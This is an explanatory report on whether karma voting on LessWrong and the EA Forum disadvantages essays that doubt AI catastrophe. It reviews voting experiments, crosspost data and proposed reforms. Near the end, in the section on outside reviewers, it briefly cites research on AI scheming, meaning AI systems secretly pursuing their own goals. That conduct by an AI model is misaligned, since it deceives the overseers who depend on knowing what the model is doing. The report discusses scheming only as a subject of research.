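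Others stay but say less. In the discussion of *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, one user said that expecting downvotes and restrictions made them "a lot less eager" to argue for unpopular views. They worried that a small group of quick or high-karma voters could use the limits to silence opposition. They evidently still commented, at least about moderation. Bad scores don't discourage everyone. Another user, who thought some of their posts had very negative scores for cultural reasons, found even hostile comments encouraging and better than silence, because they proved that someone had read the posts.

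A few downvoted writers adapt. One user told Monroe that they too had been downvoted heavily when they arrived in 2009. People advised them to read the Sequences closely and with some reverence, and they did. They learned the habits they wanted, but felt they had "killed some parts of the animal that I am" and become less kind to people very different from them. They were still glad they had done it. Someone who saw only this user's later high scores wouldn't know about these changes.

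Departures also distort measurements of bias based on the posts that remain. Suppose 100 sceptics and 100 pessimists each write a first post, and readers vote down 40 of the sceptics' posts and 20 of the pessimists'. Three-quarters of the people voted down leave, so 70 sceptics and 85 pessimists remain. If each of them posts again the next year and gets the same reception, readers will vote down posts by 10 of the 70 sceptics (14%) and 5 of the 85 pessimists (6%). A researcher who looked only at the second year would find a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 20, although readers hadn't become any fairer.

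The people who leave may also have written worse posts, in which case counting them overstates the site's loss. Those who announce their departure are probably angrier than those who lose interest. A sceptic who posts once, gets 3 points and no replies, and goes back to their own blog has no reason to complain.

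## What do measurements of voting show?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether posts that doubt AI catastrophe get less karma on LessWrong than equally good posts that predict it. A user came close to asking for one in 2023, after Grace (2023) posted about a survey of machine-learning researchers. The user expected LessWrong members with more karma to be more pessimistic about AI, but found that most participants in an informal poll of members had little karma. The biggest exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, who put the chance of doom at 80–90%. His example alone can't show whether karma and pessimism are correlated. Gerald Monroe's hand count of restricted users doesn't show this either, because it covered moderation rather than voting.

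Existing measurements cover only related questions, such as whether an early reaction influences later voters. They give some idea of how large an effect one hostile vote could have.

### Gwern's coin flips

In February 2012, the user Grognor noticed that many of LessWrong's highest-scoring articles had a first comment that began with "upvoted", and suspected that these comments were attracting votes. Someone else pointed out that a post that makes people want to upvote it will also make them want to say so.

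In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern randomized comments on posts to separate the two explanations. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin to decide whether to add a comment beginning with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted". Gwern posted the comment from a second account without actually voting. Each comment gave a stock reason, such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting", so that neither kind would contain better arguments. Gwern recorded the post's karma 30 days later. Gwern also recruited other frequent authors, but lost interest within months and stopped at 17 posts.

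The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Much of the gap comes from one post by Scott Alexander, which scored 120 points. Without it, the positive group has an average of 33 and a median of 22, compared with a median of 19 for the negative group. Gwern also used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, so one very high score has little influence. If the comments had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 11% of the time for all 17 posts (p = 0.11) and 20% of the time without Alexander's (p = 0.20).

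Gwern counted this as some evidence for an effect, because with so few posts only an implausibly large effect could have passed the usual 5% threshold. That's fair, but the small sample also means the experiment couldn't distinguish a modest effect from none. A second analysis gave a far smaller p-value by assuming that the variance of the scores equals their average, as it does for random counts. In the negative group the variance was 137 and the average 21, so that p-value is not very reliable.

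Gwern also estimated that the negative comments themselves averaged about −6.4 karma and the positive ones about −0.3. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 10.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Both kinds of comment were equally empty, but readers downvoted the criticism and mostly let the praise pass. Gwern hadn't expected this, and concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly thought-out criticism but not to "fluffy praise".

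This looks a lot like the double standard that Raemon described eleven years later, and a coin flip decided which posts got which comment. But the comments criticised individual posts, not a view about AI. "Downvoted; rather obvious" is also ruder than "Upvoted; not at all obvious", so readers may have been punishing rudeness. LessWrong also hid heavily downvoted comments, so fewer people probably saw the negative ones, which weakened the test of whether they affected the posts.

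### Does karma match later judgements?

After the first Annual Review, which covered posts from 2018, a LessWrong user compared the karma of the roughly 75 posts in the final vote with their vote totals in the Review. The correlation was 0.355. It rose to 0.425 without "Affordance Widths", a post that the user said voters had marked down heavily because of its author. These correlations mean that karma accounted for between 13% and 18% of the variation in vote totals.

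If the user was right about "Affordance Widths", it is a clear case of people voting on a post to express an opinion about something else. The calculation is also fragile, since that one post changed the result by 0.07.

Another user thought that karma tracked the Review fairly well up to about 150 points and poorly above that. This could mean that popular posts gain votes because they are already popular. Some of the highest scores may also be inflated because every vote counted at the voter's full strength until LessWrong separated ordinary from strong votes on 1 June 2018. People mostly vote in the Review for posts they have read, and more people read high-karma posts, so some correlation would appear even if karma had nothing to do with quality.

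The calculation covered only posts that had reached the final vote, which probably lowers the correlation. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of skill among professional basketball players because they have already been selected partly for height. Across all posts from 2018, karma may have distinguished good posts from bad ones much better than the correlation of 0.355 suggests.

A loose match between karma and Review votes could reflect stance bias, but it could also reflect luck, timing or fame. A closer match wouldn't have ruled out bias, because LessWrong users cast both sets of votes. If those users shared a prejudice against sceptical posts, the same posts would score lower in both, which would raise the correlation.

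Users of the EA Forum have made similar calculations there. One analysed about 5,000 posts from before April 2021 and gave each a controversy score, borrowing a formula from the discussion site Reddit:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count / larger count)

A post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 60^0.2, or about 2.3, while one with 30 of each scores 60. Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or particular people, where the user had expected ordinary political quarrels. But several of the best-received posts also criticised ideas and institutions. The user suspected that some of the controversial posts were just carelessly written, which the scores can't confirm without a separate rating of quality.

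Another EA Forum user compared comments' karma with their agreement votes in the year the forum introduced agreement voting, and found that the two were strongly related. Readers may upvote what they agree with, or better comments may be right more often. Comments with more readers may also collect more votes of both kinds, which one commenter thought was the most important explanation. Someone also noticed that nearly all the comments with the most agreement defended the movement's leaders or their actions against criticism. This shows which side had more votes in a few arguments that drew many people, but not whether equally good comments from the other side got less karma than they deserved.

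### The same post on two forums

Authors often publish the same post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. This removes two of the biggest obstacles to comparing scores between the sites, differences in text and differences in author.

*I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* analyzed 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Its author sorted the posts into six categories by hand and estimated how many karma points on LessWrong corresponded to each point on the EA Forum.

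| Category | Posts | LessWrong points per EA Forum point |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 0.80 |
| Maximization | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other cause areas | 11 | 0.34 |

So a hypothetical post about AI risk with 100 points on the EA Forum would be expected to get about 150 on LessWrong, and a post about another cause, such as animal welfare, about 34. LessWrong's readers evidently like discussing AI risk more than the EA Forum's readers do. But the categories describe a post's topic rather than its position, so an essay predicting that AI will take over and an essay explaining why it won't could both count as hypothetical.

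The author warned that outliers strongly affected the results, which is hard to avoid with this method. It assumes that a post with no karma on one site gets none on the other, and it gives posts influence in proportion to the square of their EA Forum score. Suppose ten posts each have 20 points on both sites, and an eleventh has 300 on the EA Forum and 600 on LessWrong. The estimated rate is 1.96, close to the eleventh post's ratio of 2. The author also acknowledged that the model's figure of 59% for explained variation in LessWrong karma is misleading, because the model leaves out a baseline score.

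Someone could make the same comparison by stance instead of topic. If pessimistic posts earned 1.5 LessWrong points for each EA Forum point and sceptical ones earned 0.9, LessWrong voters would be treating sceptics worse than EA Forum voters do. If the two rates were equal, both forums might be fair or both might be equally biased. Equal bias is plausible because many people use both sites.

### Random first votes

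The best evidence that an early vote changes later ones comes from other sites, where researchers cast votes at random. Without randomisation, a post's early upvotes and high final score may both be due to its quality.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor altered the ratings of comments on a news site over five months. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A comment that began with a random upvote was 32% more likely than an unaltered one to get an upvote from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average.

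Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the negative rating while others corrected it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. He also reports that the random votes led more people to vote, but found little sign that these people were unusually positive or negative. At least part of the effect came from readers changing their opinion of a comment.

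The site listed comments by time, so a downvote changed what readers thought of a comment but not whether they saw it. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the bias should be worse on a site like LessWrong that sorts comments by score.

Reddit also sorts by score, and two studies there found lasting harm from downvotes. For *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) ran a program that picked the newest Reddit post every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. The program gave each post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability and after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later the researchers recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added a parallel experiment with comments.

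| Experiment | Sample | Order of display | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments | By time | 25% higher | No lasting change on average |
| Glenski and colleagues | 93,019 Reddit posts | By score | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | By score | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

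Averages can mislead here, because a few Reddit posts score in the thousands and most get almost nothing. A random early downvote cut the median final score from 2 points to 1, but it didn't reduce a post's chance of a very high score.

A random downvote did, however, lower a comment's chance of reaching 2,000 points by 47%. Glenski and Weninger suspect this is because Reddit by default shows only the top 200 comments under a post, so losing one point can hide a comment in a long discussion.

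The effects also varied a lot between communities. Among Reddit's 500 busiest sections, a random upvote had a statistically significant effect in 22% and a random downvote in 21.6%. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, upvotes attracted more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories about economics or information technology. An argument about AI doom could resemble either group, so percentages from these sites can't be applied to LessWrong with much confidence.

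In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on theirs. If LessWrong's users believe the same about themselves, that doesn't show that they judge posts more independently than Reddit's users do.

### What could one early strong downvote do?

The experiments used votes worth one point each. According to the vote weights jimrandomh lists, a strong downvote on LessWrong from a user with 10,000 karma removes 9 points. No experiment has tested a vote of that size, but the Reddit result gives a rough range for its effect.

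A sceptical post that would have finished with 60 points loses 9 directly if a user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it in its first hour. If that vote affects later voters as much as one Reddit downvote does, they give the post 5% less, or 3 points, and it finishes with 48. If each of the 9 points has the same effect as a Reddit downvote, and the effects compound, later voters give it 38% less and it finishes with 28.

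Readers might also correct the vote, as they did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. Someone who finds a careful essay at −8 may upvote it because the score looks unfair, even though they would not have upvoted it at 12. The post might then lose only the 9 points, or fewer. LessWrong's ranking makes correction harder than it was on the news site in that experiment, because a post with a negative score soon has few readers.

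Early strong downvotes create stance bias only if they hit one side more often. Suppose 30% of sceptical posts and 10% of equally good pessimistic posts get one, and all of them would otherwise have reached 60 points. Even with the higher estimate of 32 points lost per downvoted post, the average gap between the two groups is only 6.4 points. With the lower estimate of 12 points, it is 2.4. So early strong downvotes could ruin the chances of particular posts, but they probably couldn't halve one side's average score without broader disapproval among voters.

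Comments are probably more vulnerable than posts. LessWrong collapses heavily downvoted comments, and a single strong downvote can take a new comment most of the way to that threshold, though discussions there rarely have enough comments for Reddit's limit of 200 to matter. On Reddit, timing also made more difference to comments than to posts, and the effects of a random vote generally weakened as the delay grew. A downvote from one angry regular therefore does more harm to a critic's reply in the first few minutes than it would the next day.

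Early upvotes help sceptics for the same reasons. On Reddit, a random upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A sceptic whose friends read the post first, or whose name readers recognise, gets some of this advantage, so fame could produce high scores without any difference in quality. *Good Question!* (2026), on an experiment with random upvotes on the programming site Stack Overflow, points out that such a vote both encourages the author and changes what other users see. It's hard to tell afterwards which effect made the difference.

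### Will people upvote a view they think is unpopular?

Sceptical posts might also score lower because people who agree with them hold back. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested this on Reddit in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. The spiral of silence is a theory that people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look smaller and silences more of its members.

The researchers used a language model to suggest controversial political topics, such as abortion and military spending, and asked active community members to check that the topics belonged in their communities. Participants chose the view they agreed with on each topic and estimated how many others in their community shared it. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to post the view or to upvote someone else's comment expressing it. The final sample had 439 responses from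 58 people in 12 communities.

When participants thought they were in the majority, they said they were likely to post their view about half the time and to upvote it 83.0% of the time. When they thought they were in the minority, these figures fell to 28% and 65.4%. The upvoting figures cover only views the participants held themselves, so they don't measure how people treat opinions they reject. The drop in upvoting is surprising because votes on Reddit are anonymous.

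If LessWrong's users behaved the same way, 100 sceptics reading a sceptical post would give it 65 upvotes, while 100 pessimists reading a pessimistic post would give it 83. The sceptical post would be 18 upvotes behind even without any votes from opponents.

The upvoting result is uncertain, though. Participants were also less sure of some views than of others, and people upvote more readily when they agree strongly. The average gap was 0.70 on the seven-point scale, but it shrank to 0.22 (p = 0.07) once the researchers accounted for strength of agreement and other differences. They hadn't planned this analysis. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may act differently in practice.

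The evidence on posting is firmer, and it shows what a study of karma can miss. Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the links in Reddit's main politics section leaned liberal, while only 58.6% of the active members they surveyed called themselves liberal. Judging the members by the links would have overestimated how much they agreed. LessWrong could likewise have more sceptics among its readers than its posts suggest, although nobody has checked.

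Participants were also less willing to post minority views in communities whose moderators removed more submissions. The researchers had expected the opposite, because moderation can protect people from abuse. They couldn't show that the removals caused this reluctance.

Low scores and silence may reinforce each other. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) cites research on a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found that members who eventually left had received lower scores for their dissenting comments shortly before leaving. Perhaps they left because of the scores, or perhaps they had already decided to leave and had become less polite.

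### How someone could measure stance bias

Much of what a proper study needs is already public. LessWrong lets outsiders request data about its posts, and *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to write the requests. Individual votes are private, but a study of posts' scores could do without them. It might go like this:

1. Collect every post from several years that argues about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Leave out bare links to other sites, which tend to score lower whatever they say.
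2. Remove the author's name, the score, the date and the comments. Have two people independently label each post as sceptical, pessimistic or neither, and drop the posts on which they can't agree.
3. Have different people rate the quality of each post, again without seeing its score. Half of them should be sceptics and half pessimists, and every post should get ratings from both.
4. Compare the scores of sceptical and pessimistic posts of the same quality, allowing for the author's karma, the length and the date.

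The third step is the hardest, because raters' opinions about AI can affect what they count as quality. Averaging the two groups' ratings stops either group from defining quality alone. Narrow questions also help, such as whether the post states its premises, answers the best-known objection and describes its opponents' view in a way they would accept. Some raters will recognise famous posts and remember how popular they were, so they should say when this happens. A language model wouldn't avoid this problem, because it may have seen the posts with their scores during training.

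The comparison itself could be an ordinary regression:

log score = a + b × sceptical + c × quality + d × log(author's karma) + e × log(length) + month + error

"Sceptical" is 1 for a sceptical post and 0 for a pessimistic one, so b is the difference in score between them, all else being equal. A clearly negative b would be evidence of bias against sceptics. The logarithm keeps a few very high scores from dominating the result. Posts with scores at or below zero need separate treatment, for instance by repeating the analysis with ranks. The month matters because scores rise and fall with the number of active users. On the EA Forum, average karma per post rose for years.

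Researchers who control for an author's karma must use the total from before the post appeared, since a successful post raises it. If readers have been voting sceptics down for years, sceptics have less karma because of that bias, and comparing them only with pessimists who have equally little would hide part of it. But researchers who left karma out would mistake the advantages of fame for bias, so they should report results both with and without the control.

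They would also need a lot of posts. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the gap the study should be able to detect, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists. For a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390 posts in each group and 780 in total.

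LessWrong's page of sceptical posts listed 27. Even if researchers compared those with 500 pessimistic posts, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations or more. If the natural logarithms of the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, which is a guess, a gap of that size would mean that sceptical posts get roughly half the points of equally good pessimistic ones. A penalty of 20% would probably go unnoticed. The page is far from complete, so a thorough search would find more sceptical posts, but it is doubtful that it would find 390.

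If controls for quality, author, length and date together explained half of the variation in scores, about 195 posts in each group would be enough. But posts by the same person tend to score alike, and five of the 27 were DavidW's. If each author contributed three posts, and scores of posts by the same author had a correlation of 0.3, 60% more posts would be needed, or about 625 in each group without the controls.

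If readers penalise only weak contrarian posts, as Raemon believes, the study would have to be larger still, because researchers would have to compare the gap among weak posts with the gap among strong ones. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between those two gaps needs four times as many posts, or about 1,570 in each group. There are far more comments than posts, so comments might supply the sample. But people vote on a comment partly because of what it replies to, so raters would have to read the whole discussion.

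Outsiders also can't see how many people viewed a post. When an EA Forum user asked for view counts, the site's data service returned nothing. Someone with access to the counts explained that authors would start chasing views if the counts were public. Without view counts, researchers can't easily tell whether a sceptical post scored 20 because readers disliked it or because few people opened it.

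LessWrong's team could measure this better by using its private data to compare how high-karma and low-karma users vote. Both groups vote on the same posts, so differences in the posts' quality, length and date wouldn't distort the comparison. If high-karma users rated sceptical posts lower than low-karma users did, but didn't do the same to pessimistic posts, their extra voting power would be lowering sceptics' scores. The comparison wouldn't show which group judged the posts correctly. It would need only group totals, and around the time of an early Annual Review a moderator described plans to publish similar totals for the Review's votes without identifying anyone.

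## Would other voting and admission rules treat dissent better?

The simplest proposal is to give posts the agreement vote that comments have had since 2022. Suppose 40 readers upvote a sceptical essay and 20 downvote it, with each vote worth one point, and 12 of the downvoters object only to its conclusion. If those 12 recorded disagreement instead, the essay's karma would rise from 20 to 32, and readers could still see that many people disagreed.

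A separate agreement vote on posts would reduce downvoting by readers who only dislike the conclusion. The main drawback is that it may be unclear what a vote refers to. When EA Forum users asked for this feature, the forum's team replied that a post often makes many points, so it is hard to agree or disagree with all of it. One user answered that many posts argue for a single conclusion, and people who reject it already downvote the whole post. Another idea was to let the author state the claim that readers vote on. That would suit a post like DavidW's, whose title is its claim.

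LessWrong hasn't tried agreement votes on posts, and they would probably help only somewhat, since readers mostly upvote what they agree with. But *Would it be possible to add a forum-wide search/sorting option for comments* proposes a way to find comments with high karma and high disagreement, because readers probably upvoted those for their arguments. Agreement votes on posts would let LessWrong offer a similar list of well-argued dissenting essays.

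### Equal or capped votes

Suppose ten newcomers upvote a post and two users with 10,000 karma strongly downvote it. The post would score −8 under the current rules, +8 if all votes counted equally, and 0 if strong votes were capped at 5 points. Either change would make it harder for a few established users to sink a critic's post, but also harder for them to rescue a good sceptical essay that newcomers disliked. Which effect matters more depends on whether established users are more hostile to dissent than newcomers are, and outsiders can't check that.

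On the EA Forum, one defender of weighted votes said they make moderation manageable. A critic replied that on Reddit, where all votes count equally, volunteers moderate a forum for Excel users that is about three times as active as the EA Forum. Another person doubted that Excel users face anything like the EA Forum's scandals. One person thought the discussion on Reddit's own effective altruism forum was not great, but couldn't tell whether the voting rules or the different users were responsible.

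A narrower proposal would change only the rule for hiding a text, by counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. Suppose three users strongly downvote a comment, removing 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine others give it ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each. Its score is −6, although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. Under the proposal, the downvotes would remove 9, 2 and 2 points, so the rule would treat its score as +5. This would protect a critic from a determined minority while keeping weighted votes, but it wouldn't help a critic whom most voters downvote.

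### Hiding the scores

LessWrong readers see a comment's author, karma and agreement score before its text. Turner (2026), in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, argues that this makes readers judge less independently. He proposes hiding both scores for a comment's first hour and showing them below the text after that.

Habryka replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose what to read. Turner thought readers could first glance at the bottom of a comment to see its score. Habryka considered this too laborious for long texts, although LessWrong's feed, which shortens comments, already puts the scores at the bottom.

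Hidden scores could also hurt unpopular writers. One commenter often strongly upvotes harmless posts that an early downvote has pushed below zero, and needs to see the score to do so. By default, a post at −5 disappears even from the page that lists all posts. Someone suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people have downvoted it, so that a single strong vote couldn't hide it. That would be a small change with little obvious downside.

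A stricter version would let people vote only if they hadn't seen the score. Readers in a hurry could still filter by karma, but they would give up their vote. The rule would stop the displayed score from influencing voters, which is probably how early upvotes had their effect in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. But early votes would still move a post up or down the page, so a critic's essay could sink before most people could judge it.

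LessWrong once had an "anti-kibitzing" setting that hid names and scores, and Gwern recommended it to another user. The current site lets readers hide usernames. One person who hid scores after joining lost much of their motivation to read and turned the scores back on after about a week. Someone proposed testing Turner's idea on a random group of users, but another commenter replied that they had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and learned almost nothing useful.

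### Rate limits with a right of appeal

The EA Forum's moderators replaced their few automatic rate limits with LessWrong's after noticing more new users posting poor AI-generated text. They planned to monitor how often people reached the limits and expected to adjust them.

One user worried that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people with unpopular views, and proposed several safeguards:

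- About two-thirds of the votes should be negative before a limit applies, however many points those votes remove.
- One or two bad comments among the last 20 shouldn't be enough.
- Users with low karma should be able to appeal promptly to a moderator who doesn't presume that the software was right. The message announcing the limit should tell them so.
- For users with more karma, the software should alert a moderator instead of imposing a limit.

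The two-thirds test might have made a difference to omnizoid, since downvotes were probably slightly less than two-thirds of the votes on his essay about Yudkowsky.

Moderators would have to spend time on appeals. The user expected few appeals from people with a good record, because they rarely reach the limits unless someone is downvoting them strategically. Appeals might often succeed, since LessWrong's moderators imposed no limit in 40% of the cases that a different automatic rule flagged in 2024. An appeal helps less if the moderator shares the voters' dislike of an opinion, but the critic would still learn the reason. The EA Forum's team said it would consider the suggestions once it had more data.

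### Published admission criteria

The Alignment Forum's published standard for membership is very general. More detailed criteria would define good alignment work and establish whether an essay that questions the need for the field can qualify. They would help authors whose work nobody promotes to the forum, but the administrators would lose some discretion, and some applicants would tailor their writing to the criteria.

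A new academic journal shows how hard it is to write such criteria. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in March 2026 in *An Alignment Journal*. They said reviewers would mainly judge whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding, and wouldn't require it to support a political agenda, which is encouraging for sceptics. But when a reader asked about speculative philosophy, the team answered that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing work with less objective standards. A general essay about whether AI will cause a catastrophe could be too speculative, whatever its conclusion. Clear criteria would then let a sceptic know not to submit the essay, but wouldn't get it read.

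### EigenKarma

The most radical proposal would abolish the common score. In 2023, volunteers presented a prototype in *EigenKarma* that shows each reader scores based on the votes of people they trust. The software infers this trust from the reader's own upvotes. Upvoting someone's writing also gives a little trust to the people that person has upvoted.

Suppose a forum has three users. Ana is a pessimist who has upvoted only Ben. Ben is undecided and has upvoted only Cem, a sceptic whom Ana has never read. If Ana's trust in Ben is 1 and half of the trust passes on at each step, her trust in Cem is 0.5.

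If 100 strangers who hate Cem's conclusions join the forum, nothing changes for Ana, because she has never upvoted any of them. On LessWrong today, their downvotes could hide Cem's posts from everyone. EigenKarma would protect a minority view as long as some readers value it, and one open-minded reader like Ben is enough to show it to people who disagree.

If Ben had upvoted only Ana, her trust in Cem would be zero. Even if other sceptics gave Cem a thousand upvotes, a feed based on Ana's trust would still give his posts no weight. This could happen without anyone trying to avoid the other side, because people upvoted what they agreed with, as one commenter expected most people to do. *EigenKarma* replies that badly functioning circles would at least be cut off from the rest, because good judges would stop trusting them. But pessimists and sceptics may each think the other side is the badly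 functioning circle.

Commenters raised other problems:

- A good writer may be a poor judge. One user would hate to see their upvotes for articles on mathematics turn into support for Buddhism.
- Prolific writers gain too much. Someone who upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all 5 of another's has given the first author four times as many upvotes, though they probably trust the second more. The software could cap the number of upvotes that count for any one author.
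- Nobody would know what the whole community was reading, because there would be no shared score.
- Newcomers start with no trust from anyone, so their posts may never reach a reader.
- A person could open a blank account, upvote one user and see roughly whom that user trusts.

Its developers also suggested building a forum's feed from the moderators' trust. This would preserve a shared view of the site and prevent a wave of new users from changing it quickly. But it would be worse than the present system for anyone who criticises the moderators, because readers could no longer outvote the moderators.

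The volunteers were testing EigenKarma with a prize platform, a research organisation and a few other communities. At least one Discord group used the version based on moderators' trust. LessWrong still shows every reader the same karma scores.

### Correcting scores after the vote

A site could also leave its voting rules alone and adjust the results. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed a method for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They estimate how people would have voted if they had seen every answer in the same position and with an even split of earlier votes. Their model is

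P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length, and D is its position on the page, counting from 1 at the top. The numbers λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters react to R, L and position. The sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

Suppose λ is 2, length and position have no effect, and a comment's quality, q, is 0.5. If 80% of earlier votes were positive, the next voter has an 89% chance of upvoting it. If only 20% were positive, the chance is 71%. An upvote is less likely in the second case, so it is stronger evidence of quality. The method estimates q from the sequence of votes.

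In one of Liu and colleagues' test cases, two answers each have three upvotes and three downvotes. The first answer received all its upvotes before any downvotes, while the second received upvotes and downvotes alternately. The method rates the first answer slightly lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its later upvotes followed the existing majority and its downvotes went against that majority. By the same logic, a critical comment that lost three points and then won them back deserves more than its score of zero.

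Nobody knows the true quality of Stack Exchange's answers, so Liu and colleagues compared their adjusted scores with the tone of users' comments and with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The adjusted scores agreed with GPT-4o better than raw votes did in 81% of the 120 largest communities. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings was 0.08 for raw votes and 0.26 for adjusted scores. In the philosophy community, whose arguments are perhaps closer to LessWrong's, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.17.

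LessWrong could try this on comments, which appear in a ranked list as answers do. Its team has the necessary voting records, but would have to adapt the model to weighted votes. The method corrects only for the influence of position and earlier votes. If 40% of voters downvote every sceptical comment because of its conclusion, whatever its score, the model will count their votes as evidence of low quality. The corrected scores would still be biased against sceptical comments, but might look more trustworthy than the old ones.

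### Does the field need outside reviewers?

All these reforms leave the judging to people who already use the forums. Transformer argues that this is the deeper problem. When members of a small community fund, produce and assess most of the research, a few ideas can dominate and outsiders have less reason to trust the results. Transformer cites a paper in which researchers compare work on scheming, where AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They worry that people who expect rogue AI will find it too readily in ambiguous behaviour.

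According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

A PhD student in AI safety made a similar case on the EA Forum. The student wrote that if an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and nobody reads the dispute. The student had proved a theorem about a kind of AI agent that would not aim to kill everyone, and complained that the Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader who admired the student's work replied that the theorem relied on much stronger assumptions than the complaint suggested, and the student disputed part of this. The reassuring result may have received too little attention, but a competent critic on the forum did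 eventually respond to it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026, proposes eight principles to make such criticism routine. Researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failed experiments, and have independent teams try to disprove their safety results. Critiques would appear next to the original paper, and people who find flaws would get credit. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. However, only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

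Publishing failed experiments might help sceptics most. If ten teams look for scheming and two find it, readers may currently hear only about those two.

### How peer review compares

The table compares the two forums with an ordinary academic journal and with the plans for the new alignment journal. A second *An Alignment Journal* post, from April 2026, gives most of the new journal's rules. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement, the editors were inviting selected papers first and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

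| | LessWrong | Alignment Forum | Ordinary journal | New alignment journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone, once moderators approve a first text | Members directly, others through a queue | Anyone may submit | Invited authors, then anyone |
| Speed | Immediate for approved users | Decision within three days | Often many months | Goal of about a month |
| Anonymity | Voters are anonymous | Voters are anonymous | Reviewers usually are | Reviewers are, until they accept a paper |
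| Reasons for rejection | Usually for a first text, none for downvotes | At least one sentence | Usually reviewers' reports | Reviewers' comments, which the author may publish |
| Appeal | Message the moderators or complain publicly | Ask the administrators | Usually to the editor | Undecided in April 2026 |

A journal's main advantage for a dissenter is that somebody has to read the whole argument, whereas LessWrong's moderators have about a minute for a newcomer's text. The new journal's organisers expect to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper. At that price, reviewing the roughly 20 texts that LessWrong's moderators check each day would cost about $22 million a year, so no forum could afford to do this for everyone.

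The main disadvantage of conference review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. By then, a reply to a popular post about AI doom has lost most of its potential readers.

Peer review has its own orthodoxy. The organisers of the new journal say traditional journals are too conservative and machine-learning conferences focus too much on short-term gains in capability. According to Krueger, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. The pessimists were the dissenters then, and forums let them develop their ideas without a journal's approval. Reviewers do accept some of this work, including a paper by the same PhD student on how advanced AI could cause human extinction. But even if many academics share a sceptic's doubts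 about AI doom, journals will probably not publish every unpopular view.

The new journal may not be far outside the community either. One reader said its announcement seemed to address LessWrong users, with phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "status-chasing bottleneck". The team answered that they tended to talk that way. Reviewers will also see authors' names, so a famous critic could still have an advantage over an unknown one. The organisers admit that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected and remain anonymous. But they plan to let rejected authors publish the whole discussion, which neither forum offers. A sceptic who suspected bias could then show others the reviewers' objections.
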